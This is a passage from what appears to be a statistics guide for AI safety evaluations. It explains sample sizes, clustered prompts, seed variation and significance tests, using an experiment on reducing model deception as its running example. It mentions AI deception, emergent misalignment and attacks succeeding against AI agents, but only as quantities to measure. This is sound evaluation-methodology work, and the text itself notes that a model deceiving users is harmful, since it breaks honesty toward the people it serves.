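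A one-sided test would be a questionable choice for the deception experiment. The researcher hopes for a reduction, but would also want to know if the training method made the model more deceptive.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing items that are unlikely to change, since they cost money and add nothing to the test. They ran the 8B model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those whose outcome never varied. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements with two altered models. The method works for detecting accidental damage, but in safety research it could remove items that an intervention is supposed to change. For example, it would drop an item on which the untreated model always deceives, because the outcome never varies between repeats.

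### Noise from items and noise from answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can deceive on one attempt at an item and not on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, five times at each of four levels of randomness, and had an AI judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At the highest level, the label varied across the five attempts on 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, though some of this variation may come from the judge.

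Pairing does not remove this noise, because each model's random choices are its own. If each model answers each of n items K times, the variance of the paired difference is

[item variance + (answer variance of A + answer variance of B)/K] / n

The item variance measures how much the true difference between the models varies from item to item. Pairing reduces this variance, while collecting repeated answers to each item reduces the variance that comes from randomness in the models' answers.

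Wang found that, in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers to the same item usually adds more noise than the choice of items, so pairing works well with averaging many answers per item. HumanEval is a programming benchmark with 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

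In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points (13.3 and 7.6 without intermediate rounding). Miller's formula implies that further answers to the same questions could not lower it below about 6.6 points. If 1,980 questions were available, collecting one answer to each would take the same total number of answers and lower the minimum detectable effect to 4.2 points.

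If every answer uses the same share of the budget, new items are generally at least as good as repeated answers, because they reduce both the noise from the choice of items and the noise from variation in the model's answers. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested this in *Agentic RAG Evaluation* on systems that search the web before answering. For the same amount of model computation, 446 questions with one final answer per search gave a standard error 33% lower than 174 questions with five final answers per search. When the budget was measured in money, the results did not settle which design was better, whatever the price of a search.

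Sampling several answers per item is most useful when items are scarce. Suppose that in the running example, with 15% discordance, the variance of 0.1475 consists of 0.10 from sampling answers and 0.0475 from items. With five answers per item from each model, the researcher needs 212 items instead of 463, but 2,120 answers instead of 926. Even with unlimited answers per item, the researcher would still need 149 items.

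The analysis must average the answers to each item before comparing the models. Kübler and colleagues explain why with an extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer every time. Suppose that among 100 items, 10 improve and 5 worsen, so p = 0.20. Repeating the evaluation four times and counting every answer as a new item gives 40 and 20, and p falls to 0.01 although the researcher has learned nothing. For averaged scores, they replace McNemar's test with a permutation test. A program randomly swaps the two models' scores on each item, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. (Items that are related to one another need a further correction.)

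Miller advises against another apparent solution, lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. In the earlier example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the questions are true/false, a model at temperature zero always gives the likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the noise from answers but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per item, the total variance is therefore still 1/4. Ning and colleagues saw much the same in practice. Temperature zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but barely changed the standard error of their comparison (2.38 points, against 2.36).

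Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour under study. A model that deceives 20% of the time on every item might never deceive at temperature zero.

Researchers can also pair some of the randomness in how the models generate text. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers for choosing words, so that similar models would tend to make the same choices. This leaves the expected difference between the models unchanged. The method needed up to 75% fewer samples for very similar models, such as compressed versions of one original, but saved almost none for very different ones. It should suit experiments that compare two versions of one model, though it requires control over how both generate text.

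In the few cases where the researcher cares only about the particular items in the set, as with a driving test whose questions are all public, the noise from answers is the only noise to measure, according to Wang. A deception evaluation is normally meant to show how the model behaves on questions outside the set, so the noise from items matters too.

### Differences between training runs

Pairing removes differences between items but not differences between training runs. If the researcher trained the treated model again with another random seed, its deception rate might be a few points higher or lower. A seed can shift the results on many items in the same direction, and a paired test cannot separate this shift from an effect of the training method. The test shows whether these two models differ, and adding items or answers only makes that conclusion more precise.

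Wang checked this by comparing models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds made no difference to the models' underlying ability, about 5% of pairs should have differed significantly at the 0.05 level. Fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but more did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, so two runs of the same training method can differ significantly. An unlucky run can also hide the benefit of a method that usually works. To find out how much the deception rate varies between runs, the researcher has to train more models.

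## When prompts are related and count for less than their number

The sample sizes so far assume that items are independent, but items in safety evaluations are often related. A researcher may write one template, such as a customer asking an AI sales agent about a known defect, and fill in 20 different products. Other evaluations ask several questions about one passage, translate each question into ten languages, or sample the same scenario many times. When several agents share an environment, one agent's lie can change what all the others do. Items or responses that tend to succeed or fail together form a cluster. If a model deceives on one prompt from a template, it is more likely to deceive on the others, so the twentieth prompt adds much less information than the first.

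### The design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the model deceives on 20% of prompts overall. If the model deceives on one prompt from a template, the chance that it deceives on another from the same template is 44% (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), compared with 14% if it answers the first prompt honestly.

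If a template has m prompts and each outcome has variance v, the variance of the template's total would be m × v under independence. Correlation adds v × correlation for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts, which multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

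Suppose the researcher in the running example gives each arm 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, and each arm has its own templates. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 149 independent ones. The standard error of the difference rises from 1.7 to 4.4 points, and the power to detect a fall in deception from 20% to 15% drops from 84% to 21%. Other designs with the same correlation give these results:

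| Templates per arm | Prompts per template | Total prompts per arm | Equivalent independent prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 51% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 21% |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 | 22% |

Writing ten times as many prompts from the same 50 templates adds little power. Even an unlimited number would give only as much power as 50/0.3, or about 167, independent prompts. With 20 prompts per template, 80% power requires about 6,050 prompts per arm, from about 303 templates.

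Ignoring the templates makes false positives far more common. If a researcher uses a standard error of 1.7 points when the correct value is 4.4, a training method that does nothing would produce a significant result about 45% of the time. Ignoring the templates also makes null results look more conclusive than they are. If the observed reduction is one point, the researcher would report an interval from −2.3 to +4.3 points, which seems to rule out the hoped-for five-point reduction. The correct interval, from −7.6 to +9.6, includes it.

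### The clustered standard error

Researchers rarely know the intraclass correlation in advance, but they can calculate a standard error that allows for it from the data. Miller gives the formula for an average score over n items:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items in the same cluster, and s̄ is the average score over all items. The sum covers every ordered pair of items within every cluster. A pair's product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it, so clusters whose items have similar scores increase the standard error. If items within clusters are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all items in a cluster have the same score, each cluster counts as one observation.

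An almost identical calculation is easier to picture. It adds up the differences between each cluster's scores and the overall average, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If the average rate is 20%, a template with 20 prompts should produce four deceptive answers. If it produces ten, its total is 6 and it adds 36 to the sum of squares, whereas 20 independent prompts would add 3.2 on average.

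Miller applied the formula to the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Miller's ratios. The correlations are approximate because they were calculated as if all the clusters in a benchmark were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
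| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (maths questions, each in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 | 0.09 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. Because correlations vary between evaluations, a researcher should estimate the correlation from earlier data on a similar evaluation before planning a new one.

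### Choosing the clusters and pairing the models

The clusters should be the largest groups within which outcomes are plausibly related. In a game with several agents, the cluster is the whole game. For repeated answers to one item, the cluster is the item, and averaging the answers before the analysis accounts for this clustering. All of a model's answers also share one training run, so training runs are the top level of clustering.

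Sometimes prompts could plausibly be clustered at two levels, such as by template or by broader topic. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026), a guide for economists, explains the risks of each choice. Clustering by template is invalid if outcomes are related across templates within a topic, but clustering by topic is unreliable if there are only a few topics, because the formula then relies on noisy estimates of many correlations that may be zero. MacKinnon recommends tests of the finer level against the coarser one as diagnostics, not as an automatic rule.

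Prompts can also be clustered in two ways at once. If a researcher combines every template with each of 30 user personas, two prompts may be related because they share a template or because they share a persona. Two-way clustering allows for both, but by chance its estimated standard error is sometimes smaller than both one-way estimates. MacKinnon describes one remedy, which is to calculate all three standard errors and use the largest.

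Giving both models the same prompts can shrink the problem. Miller's paired version of the formula replaces each score with the difference between the two models' scores on that item. A template that makes both models deceptive then contributes nothing, and clustering matters only if the effect of the training method varies between templates. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, with a discordance rate of 15%. Power depends on how strongly the differences are correlated within templates:

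| Correlation of the differences | Design effect | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 36% |

A researcher can't assume that the correlation between results on prompts from the same template is small. For example, a method that teaches a model to disclose product defects, but not to admit its own mistakes, would improve the responses to nearly all the prompts from some templates and to none from others.

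McNemar's test treats every item on which the models disagree as a separate coin toss, so it needs replacing when items are clustered. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, show how much this can matter. They tested AI agents on 400 cases, 40 from each of ten scenarios, under two orderings of the agents' tools. With an agent based on the model Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 attacks succeeded only under the first ordering and 7 only under the second, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.0002. They then added up the differences within each scenario and flipped the signs of the ten totals at random, to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large. This gave p = 0.41. For Llama-3.1-8B, where the counts were 84 and 9, the p-value went from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.027. (All these p-values include a correction for the number of agents tested.)

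For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the success rate was higher under the first ordering in six of the ten scenarios and lower in two. Ten scenarios are too few to tell whether that pattern would hold in new ones.

### When there are few clusters

The clustered formula estimates the noise from the cluster totals, so its reliability depends far more on the number of clusters than on the number of items. With only five clusters, the estimate is very uncertain. It is also too small on average, because the formula measures deviations from the sample average, which lies closer to the data than the true average does.

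For clusters of equal size, the usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with a larger value from the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.01 for 50 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. With neither change, and if the cluster totals follow a bell curve, a test at the 0.05 level has a false positive rate of about 6% with 50 clusters, 10% with ten and 15% with five.

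An old rule of thumb is that about 42 clusters are enough. MacKinnon calls this a severe over-simplification, because the clusters also need to be reasonably similar. Adding a cluster of 10 observations to 19 clusters of 500 each does little harm, but adding one of 10,000 makes every method very unreliable, because that cluster then contains more than half the data. Some software reports an "effective number of clusters" that takes such differences into account. With 50 clusters, MacKinnon would expect trouble if the effective number were about 11, but not if it were about 49.

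Two other methods often work better than the standard formula. The cluster jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time and calculates the standard error from how much the estimate moves. The wild cluster bootstrap creates thousands of artificial datasets with no effect by multiplying all the deviations in each cluster by +1 or −1 at random. It then counts how often their test statistics are as extreme as the real one. With five clusters there are only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme statistic, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. Analysts with very few clusters draw the multipliers from a wider set of values. MacKinnon warns that no method is reliable in every case and advises using several to see whether they agree.

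### Hierarchical models

Another approach is to model the clusters directly. A hierarchical or mixed model treats each template's deception rate as a draw from a distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution along with each template's rate. If a template has only a few prompts, the model pulls that template's estimated rate towards the centre, which statisticians call partial pooling.

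In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations. It is Bayesian, so the researcher also specifies a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. They recommend the package especially when there are fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, as can happen when one agent task costs hundreds of dollars.

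One of their examples shows extreme clustering. They gave several models the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, usually with ten attempts per task. On most tasks a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so attempts after the first added almost no information. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted the data better than one that did not.

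A hierarchical model corrects only for the levels that the researcher includes. Luettgau and colleagues fitted one to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their model had a level for the domain (coding or reasoning) but none for passages, although many of the reasoning questions came from RACE-H and shared passages. For the reasoning questions, at 84% correct, their 95% interval runs from 83% to 85%, and so does an ordinary one. They warn that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their model's intervals, but they are comparing a single standard error with a 95% interval. Two domains also give very little information about how much domains vary in general, so the prior heavily influences any conclusion about overall performance.

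Their rule for null results is a bigger problem, because it is easier to pass when one model has little data. They propose calling two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose the untreated model answers 20% of 10,000 items deceptively, and the treated model answers three of only 20 deceptively. The treated model's interval runs from roughly 5% to 35% and contains the untreated model's, so the models count as equivalent even though the best estimate is the five-point reduction that the researcher hoped for.

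Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also recommend mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Only generalized accuracy includes the noise from the choice of items, so a difference between two models can be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

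When prompts are built from templates, the standard error also depends on whether the estimate is for those templates or for new ones. Suppose a model deceives on 20% of 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The standard error is 1.1 points for the rate on new prompts from the same 50 templates, and 3.3 points for the rate on prompts from new templates. A null result can therefore be precise for the templates in the evaluation but give little evidence about deception on other templates.

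Keller and colleagues tested their approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. The models answered individual table questions more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeating questions would therefore help less on the table task, and adding new ones would help more.

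### Comparing a system with itself

Every formula here is valid only if the researcher has identified the clusters. The researcher can check this by evaluating an unchanged system repeatedly and seeing whether its scores vary as much as the formula predicts. If they vary more, the outcomes are linked in a way the identified clusters don't account for.

Bounite and Iklassov evaluated seven agents repeatedly on the same cases and compared the variance of each agent's success rate with the variance expected if cases were independent. The expected variance is d/(2n), where n is the number of cases and d is the share of cases on which two evaluations disagree. For Llama-3.1-8B, d was 14.2% over 400 cases, which predicts a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.09. Averaged over the seven agents, the variance was 1.7 times the prediction. Only 1.6%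 of 20,000 simulations with independent cases produced a ratio that high.

The cause was probably a single random seed in the evaluation software, which set the order of the tools in all 400 cases, so changing the seed affected many cases together. When Bounite and Iklassov gave each case its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9. A variance 1.7 times what the formula assumes would raise a test's false positive rate from 5% to about 13%. Counting false positives would not have revealed the problem. McNemar's test found significant differences in 3 of 52 comparisons of an agent with itself, about what a sound test would give, but 52 overlapping comparisons are too few to distinguish a 5% false positive rate from a 13% one.

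To detect clustering by template, a researcher can split the templates into two random halves, compare the same model's scores on the two halves, and repeat this with many different splits. About 5% of the comparisons should be significant. With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3 within each template, a test that ignores templates would find a significant difference in about 45% of the comparisons. Repeating the evaluation on the same prompts cannot reveal this clustering, because the templates never change.

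A self-comparison also needs enough repeats. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a measure of whether training teaches a model to solve new problems. The measure takes the maths problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts and calculates the share it solves at least twice in 128 attempts after training. If the model has not been trained between the two evaluations, any such gain is noise. The first comparison of an unchanged model with itself found no gains in 25 problems, which suggested a false-gain rate of zero. Eleven evaluations of the unchanged model allowed 110 before-and-after comparisons, and the average rate across them was 5.8%. One self-training method had scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a real gain against a baseline of zero.

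Xu and colleagues then asked how many evaluations of the unchanged model would have been enough. Estimates based on four of the 11 ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine for every estimate to fall within two percentage points of the figure from all 11. Nine may still be too few, because any nine of the 11 contain most of the full set's data and are bound to give a similar estimate. The number will also differ for other measures and benchmarks. Researchers may be able to get more baselines without extra runs, because when several arms of a study start from the same model, each arm's evaluation before training is another evaluation of the unchanged model.

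## Why the number of training runs often matters more than the number of prompts

The earlier experiment, with 10,000 items per arm and deception rates of 20.0% and 19.8%, looked like good evidence against a five-point reduction because its interval was only −0.9 to +1.3 points. That interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items, but it applies to the training methods only if each run represents its method perfectly. If the deception rate instead has a standard deviation of four points between runs that differ only in random seed, the interval for the method's effect with one run per arm is −10.9 to +11.3 points. A five-point reduction is well inside that range.

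### Claims about a model and claims about a method

The narrow interval is still correct for the two models the researcher tested. A company deciding whether to release one of them needs to know how that model behaves, not what another run would have produced. But a researcher who writes that "the method does not reduce deception" is using one run to make a claim about models that nobody has trained yet.

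In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact and the procedure that created it. They released 25 copies of Google's language model BERT that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Other researchers can use the copies to check whether a finding about BERT holds for the training procedure or only for one copy.

A significance test that accounts only for variation between items often leads to wrong conclusions about a method. Suppose each arm has one run and 903 items, and the standard deviation between runs is four points. A method with no effect would produce a significant difference about 54% of the time. With 5,000 items per arm, this rises to 78%, because the test gets better at detecting chance differences between the two models. If the method cuts deception by five points, the 903-item test has a 60% chance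 of a significant reduction, a 32% chance of a non-significant result and an 8% chance of a significant increase.

Sometimes the comparison is with an existing model that nobody will retrain. *RealGuard* (2026) reports three training runs of a safeguard model at each of three sizes and compares their scores with those of a published competitor, which it treats as fixed. At the smallest size, the improvement is 1.21 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.62. This supports the claim that the new method produces better safeguards than that particular model, but not that it beats the competitor's method, since another training run of that method might have scored higher.

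Even a large number of runs supports claims only about runs of the same kind. If every run fine-tunes the same base model, the result applies to new fine-tuning runs on that model but may not hold for other base models.

### Dividing effort between runs and prompts

Suppose each arm has R runs and each run answers its own random draw of n prompts. The variance of the difference between the two arms is

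2 × (run variance / R + item variance / (R × n))

The run variance is the square of the standard deviation between runs, here 0.04² = 0.0016. The item variance is p(1 − p), which averages 0.144 across the two arms when the true rates are 20% and 15%. Adding runs reduces both terms, but adding prompts reduces only the item-variance term.

With 500 prompts per run, the item variance contributes 0.144/500 = 0.0003, less than a fifth of the run variance. For 80% power, the five-point difference has to equal 2.8 standard errors, so each arm needs R = 7.85 × 2 × 0.0019/0.0025, or about 12 runs. The researcher also has to estimate the noise from the runs themselves, which requires a t-test and adds about one run per arm, for a total of 13. With 5,000 prompts per run, the total is still about 11, and unlimited prompts would barely lower it.

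In the formula for clustered items, each training run is a cluster. The prompts within a run have an intraclass correlation of only 0.011, but with 500 prompts the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.011, or about 6.5. The 500 prompts therefore give only as much information as 77 independent ones, and adding more prompts to the same run can't raise that number above about 90.

The table shows the power to detect a fall from 20% to 15% with a t-test on the run averages:

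| Runs per arm | 100 prompts per run | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| 5 | 24% | 36% | 41% |
| 13 | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| 20 | 80% | 94% | 97% |

An experiment with three runs per arm, a common number in published work, has about a 22% chance of detecting the effect, even with 5,000 prompts per run, or 15,000 answers per arm. Using 20 runs with 100 prompts each raises the power to 80% with only 2,000 answers per arm.

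Runs usually cost far more than answers, so the best split depends on the price of each. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

n = √[(item variance / run variance) × (cost of a run / cost of a prompt)]

In the example, the ratio of the variances is about 90. If training a model costs as much as generating and judging 10,000 answers, the best number of prompts per run is about 950. If it costs as much as 1,000 answers, the best number is 300. A researcher with more money should then add runs, each with the same number of prompts.

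### When all runs answer the same items

Most experiments give every run the same items. As in any paired comparison, the difficulty that all the models share then cancels out, and the variance becomes

2 × (run variance / R + leftover variance / (R × n)) + effect variance / n

The leftover variance comes from differences in how individual runs handle particular items and from randomness in the answers. The effect variance measures how much the method's true effect differs from item to item. Using the same items in both arms doesn't reduce the run variance, so in the running example it can eliminate at most about two of the 13 runs per arm. The last term, which matters only for claims about new items, doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows, because every model answers the same n items.

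*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of noise separately. The experiment compared small agents with and without a memory, trained to find a red ball in a maze-like grid. It used 30 seeds for each type, and every trained agent played the same 64 test maps several times. With one evaluation per run, detecting a true gap of five points would take 43 seeds per type. Evaluating each agent three times would lower this only to 36, because most of the noise came from real differences between runs.

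Estimating the gap to within five points would take 21 seeds per arm for those 64 maps but 178 per arm for new maps, because the size of the gap varied between maps. Adding maps would improve the estimate for new maps far more than adding seeds.

By contrast, another common summary, a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, was 76% evaluation noise. Replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds per arm, or 46 with three evaluations per run. Reveron-Fonseca therefore recommends a short pilot with repeated evaluations to find out which source of noise dominates before choosing a design.

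To analyse such data, Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap. This method draws a random set of runs and a random set of test items many times, both with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results reflects noise from both the runs and the test items. The method can't make up for a lack of runs, because resampling only three runs understates the variance between runs by about a third on average.

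### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

A permutation test compares the arms without assuming that the run averages follow a bell curve. If the training method has no effect, the six scores from three treated and three untreated runs would have been the same whichever three runs were treated. The test calculates the difference between the arms for each of the 20 ways to choose three treated runs out of six. The p-value is the share of those 20 differences that are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

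With three treated and three untreated runs, the strongest possible result is that every treated run produces a less deceptive model than every untreated run. There are 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping all of them gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the p-value in a two-sided permutation test is 2/20, or 0.10. The result therefore can't be significant at the 0.05 level, however well the method works.

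| Runs per arm | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest p-value, separate runs | Smallest p-value, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The last column covers experiments that match each treated run with an untreated run. The labels can then swap only within a pair, which leaves fewer arrangements, so at least six pairs are necessary.

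*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a language model, with three runs each. On all four measures, every run of one method beat every run of the other. An exact Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, gave p = 0.10 each time, the lowest two-sided value possible with three runs per method. The paper correctly notes that this is "not a null result". Welch's t-test on the same runs gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008.

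The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and uses the distance between them as evidence. That assumption may be reasonable, but three runs are too few to check it. A researcher with three runs per arm can choose a permutation test that can't reach significance or a t-test that relies on an untested assumption and has 19% power in the running example. A null result from either test is weak evidence against the method.

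The smallest possible p-value also matters when a study makes several comparisons. With five runs per arm it is 0.008, and multiplying it by ten to correct for ten comparisons raises it to 0.08.

Researchers can lower the smallest p-value a test can produce by adding runs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), the first three runs per arm could not have reached significance whatever they scored, so the researchers added three more per arm with the same code and settings. The six runs in one arm scored between 0.69 and 0.76, and the six in the other scored between 0.90 and 0.91.

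### A null result that more runs overturned

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) tested a way to train vision models by searching for the scenes that are hardest for them. It trained five runs per method and measured the worst error that a strong search could find in each trained model. In 13 of 16 comparisons, all five runs of the new method beat all five of the alternative, giving p = 0.0079, the lowest value possible with five runs per method.

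The three exceptions were all on one task, judging the angle of surfaces in an image, where the p-values were 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15. Four of the new method's five runs had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth reached 44 degrees, about as bad as ordinary training. The new method still had the best average, but because of that one run, its advantage over its rivals was not statistically significant.

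Nugent and Deng then repeated this task with 15 runs per method. The new method was significantly better than every alternative (p = 0.002 or less), and the estimated effects hardly changed. Ordinary training's average worst error was 1.63 times the new method's in the first experiment and 1.62 times in the second. Two of the 15 new runs also had errors above 40 degrees, which showed that the earlier unusual run reflected how the method behaves.

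Simulations estimated how much the first experiment could have detected by drawing runs at random from the original five and assuming that the alternatives' errors were 1.5 times as large. The power was 0.33 with five runs per method, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with 15. The factor of 1.5 was chosen after seeing the data and is close to the observed ratios, so the 0.33 partly restates the original p-values. The repeat with 15 runs is much better evidence that the original null results were false negatives.

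### How much runs vary in practice

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, have worried for years about how much results vary with the random seed. In 2018, Colas and colleagues published power calculations for choosing the number of seeds. Studies of language models have since found that the variation between seeds can be larger than the effects under study.

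Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between versions of their training data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had interpreted, so they withdrew five conclusions. The usual error bar for their 1,000 test items was ±3.4 points, which did not account for the larger source of noise, the variation between training runs.

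The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points, but three runs give a very rough estimate, and the 95% interval for the true value is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using 4.4, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that 90% power would require about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect (6.3 points) and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Across the 95% interval, the number required for the 3.2-point effect ranges from 11 to nearly 1,600 runs per arm. Ten runs would have narrowed the interval to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

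The three scores also suggest that results may not follow a bell curve across runs. Two scores were almost identical and the third was much lower. The model from that third run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Results have also varied widely between runs in trials of inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training in the hope that the model won't show it when not asked. When a method either works or fails, the average is a poor summary, and researchers may want to compare how often runs fail. That takes many runs, because each provides only one yes-or-no observation. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from one in three to one in ten would take about 45 runs per arm.

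Some measures were more stable. The same three models had typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, and all of them reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A researcher therefore can't assume that the standard deviation for accuracy also applies to deception.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a standard deviation of about five points between runs. With that much variation, 80% power requires 16 runs per arm to detect a gain of five points, 44 for three points and 99 for two points. Many published gains are about two points, and Verma notes that almost nobody trains a hundred models to support a gain of that size.

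The spread across runs can also differ between the arms of one experiment. In *PRIOR* (2026), which compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.19 points in one arm and 1.08 in the other. With so few runs, chance could explain that gap. The six-run experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* gives stronger evidence of a difference, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 2.6 points. If a researcher measures the spread only in the untreated arm, the power calculation may be far too optimistic. When the two spreads differ, the formula should use the sum of the two run variances instead of twice one of them.

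Two runs per arm leave even more room for confusion. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and they called these consistent. Three others showed one with only one seed:

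| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (significant) | 4.42 (significant) | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) | 0.67 |

Counting significant seeds repeats the mistake of treating the difference between "significant" and "not significant" as a finding. Two of the inconsistent models have a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B, which counts as consistent, and all ten estimates point in the same direction. The second seed changed which models passed the test, but two seeds can't show whether the effect is present in only some runs or the evaluation was too noisy to detect it every time.

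### Getting more from a few runs

If a researcher can't do 13 runs per arm, matching the seeds may help. The researcher pairs each treated run with an untreated run that has the same initial weights and order of training data, then compares the two within each pair. If the scores within pairs correlate at 0.5, about eight pairs give the same power as 13 separate runs per arm. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends setting a seed for every source of randomness, using the same seeds within each pair, and changing all of them between pairs.

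Pairing seeds reduces variance only if a seed that gives a high result in one arm also tends to give a high result in the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared a simulated economy with and without a basic income, where a government learns its tax policy, and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between the arms. With 22 seeds, the interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing and −0.097 to +0.018 when it ignored it. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles on, and that the basic income then makes only a small adjustment.

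Reveron-Fonseca also matched seeds, apparently with no benefit. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points in the two arms, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12 points. The published interval implies almost exactly the same standard deviation for the matched differences. The two kinds of agent had different architectures, so sharing a seed may not have made their runs much more alike. Two versions of one language model should have more in common, but a method that changes the training data also changes what the model learns at each step, so runs with the same seed may soon diverge.

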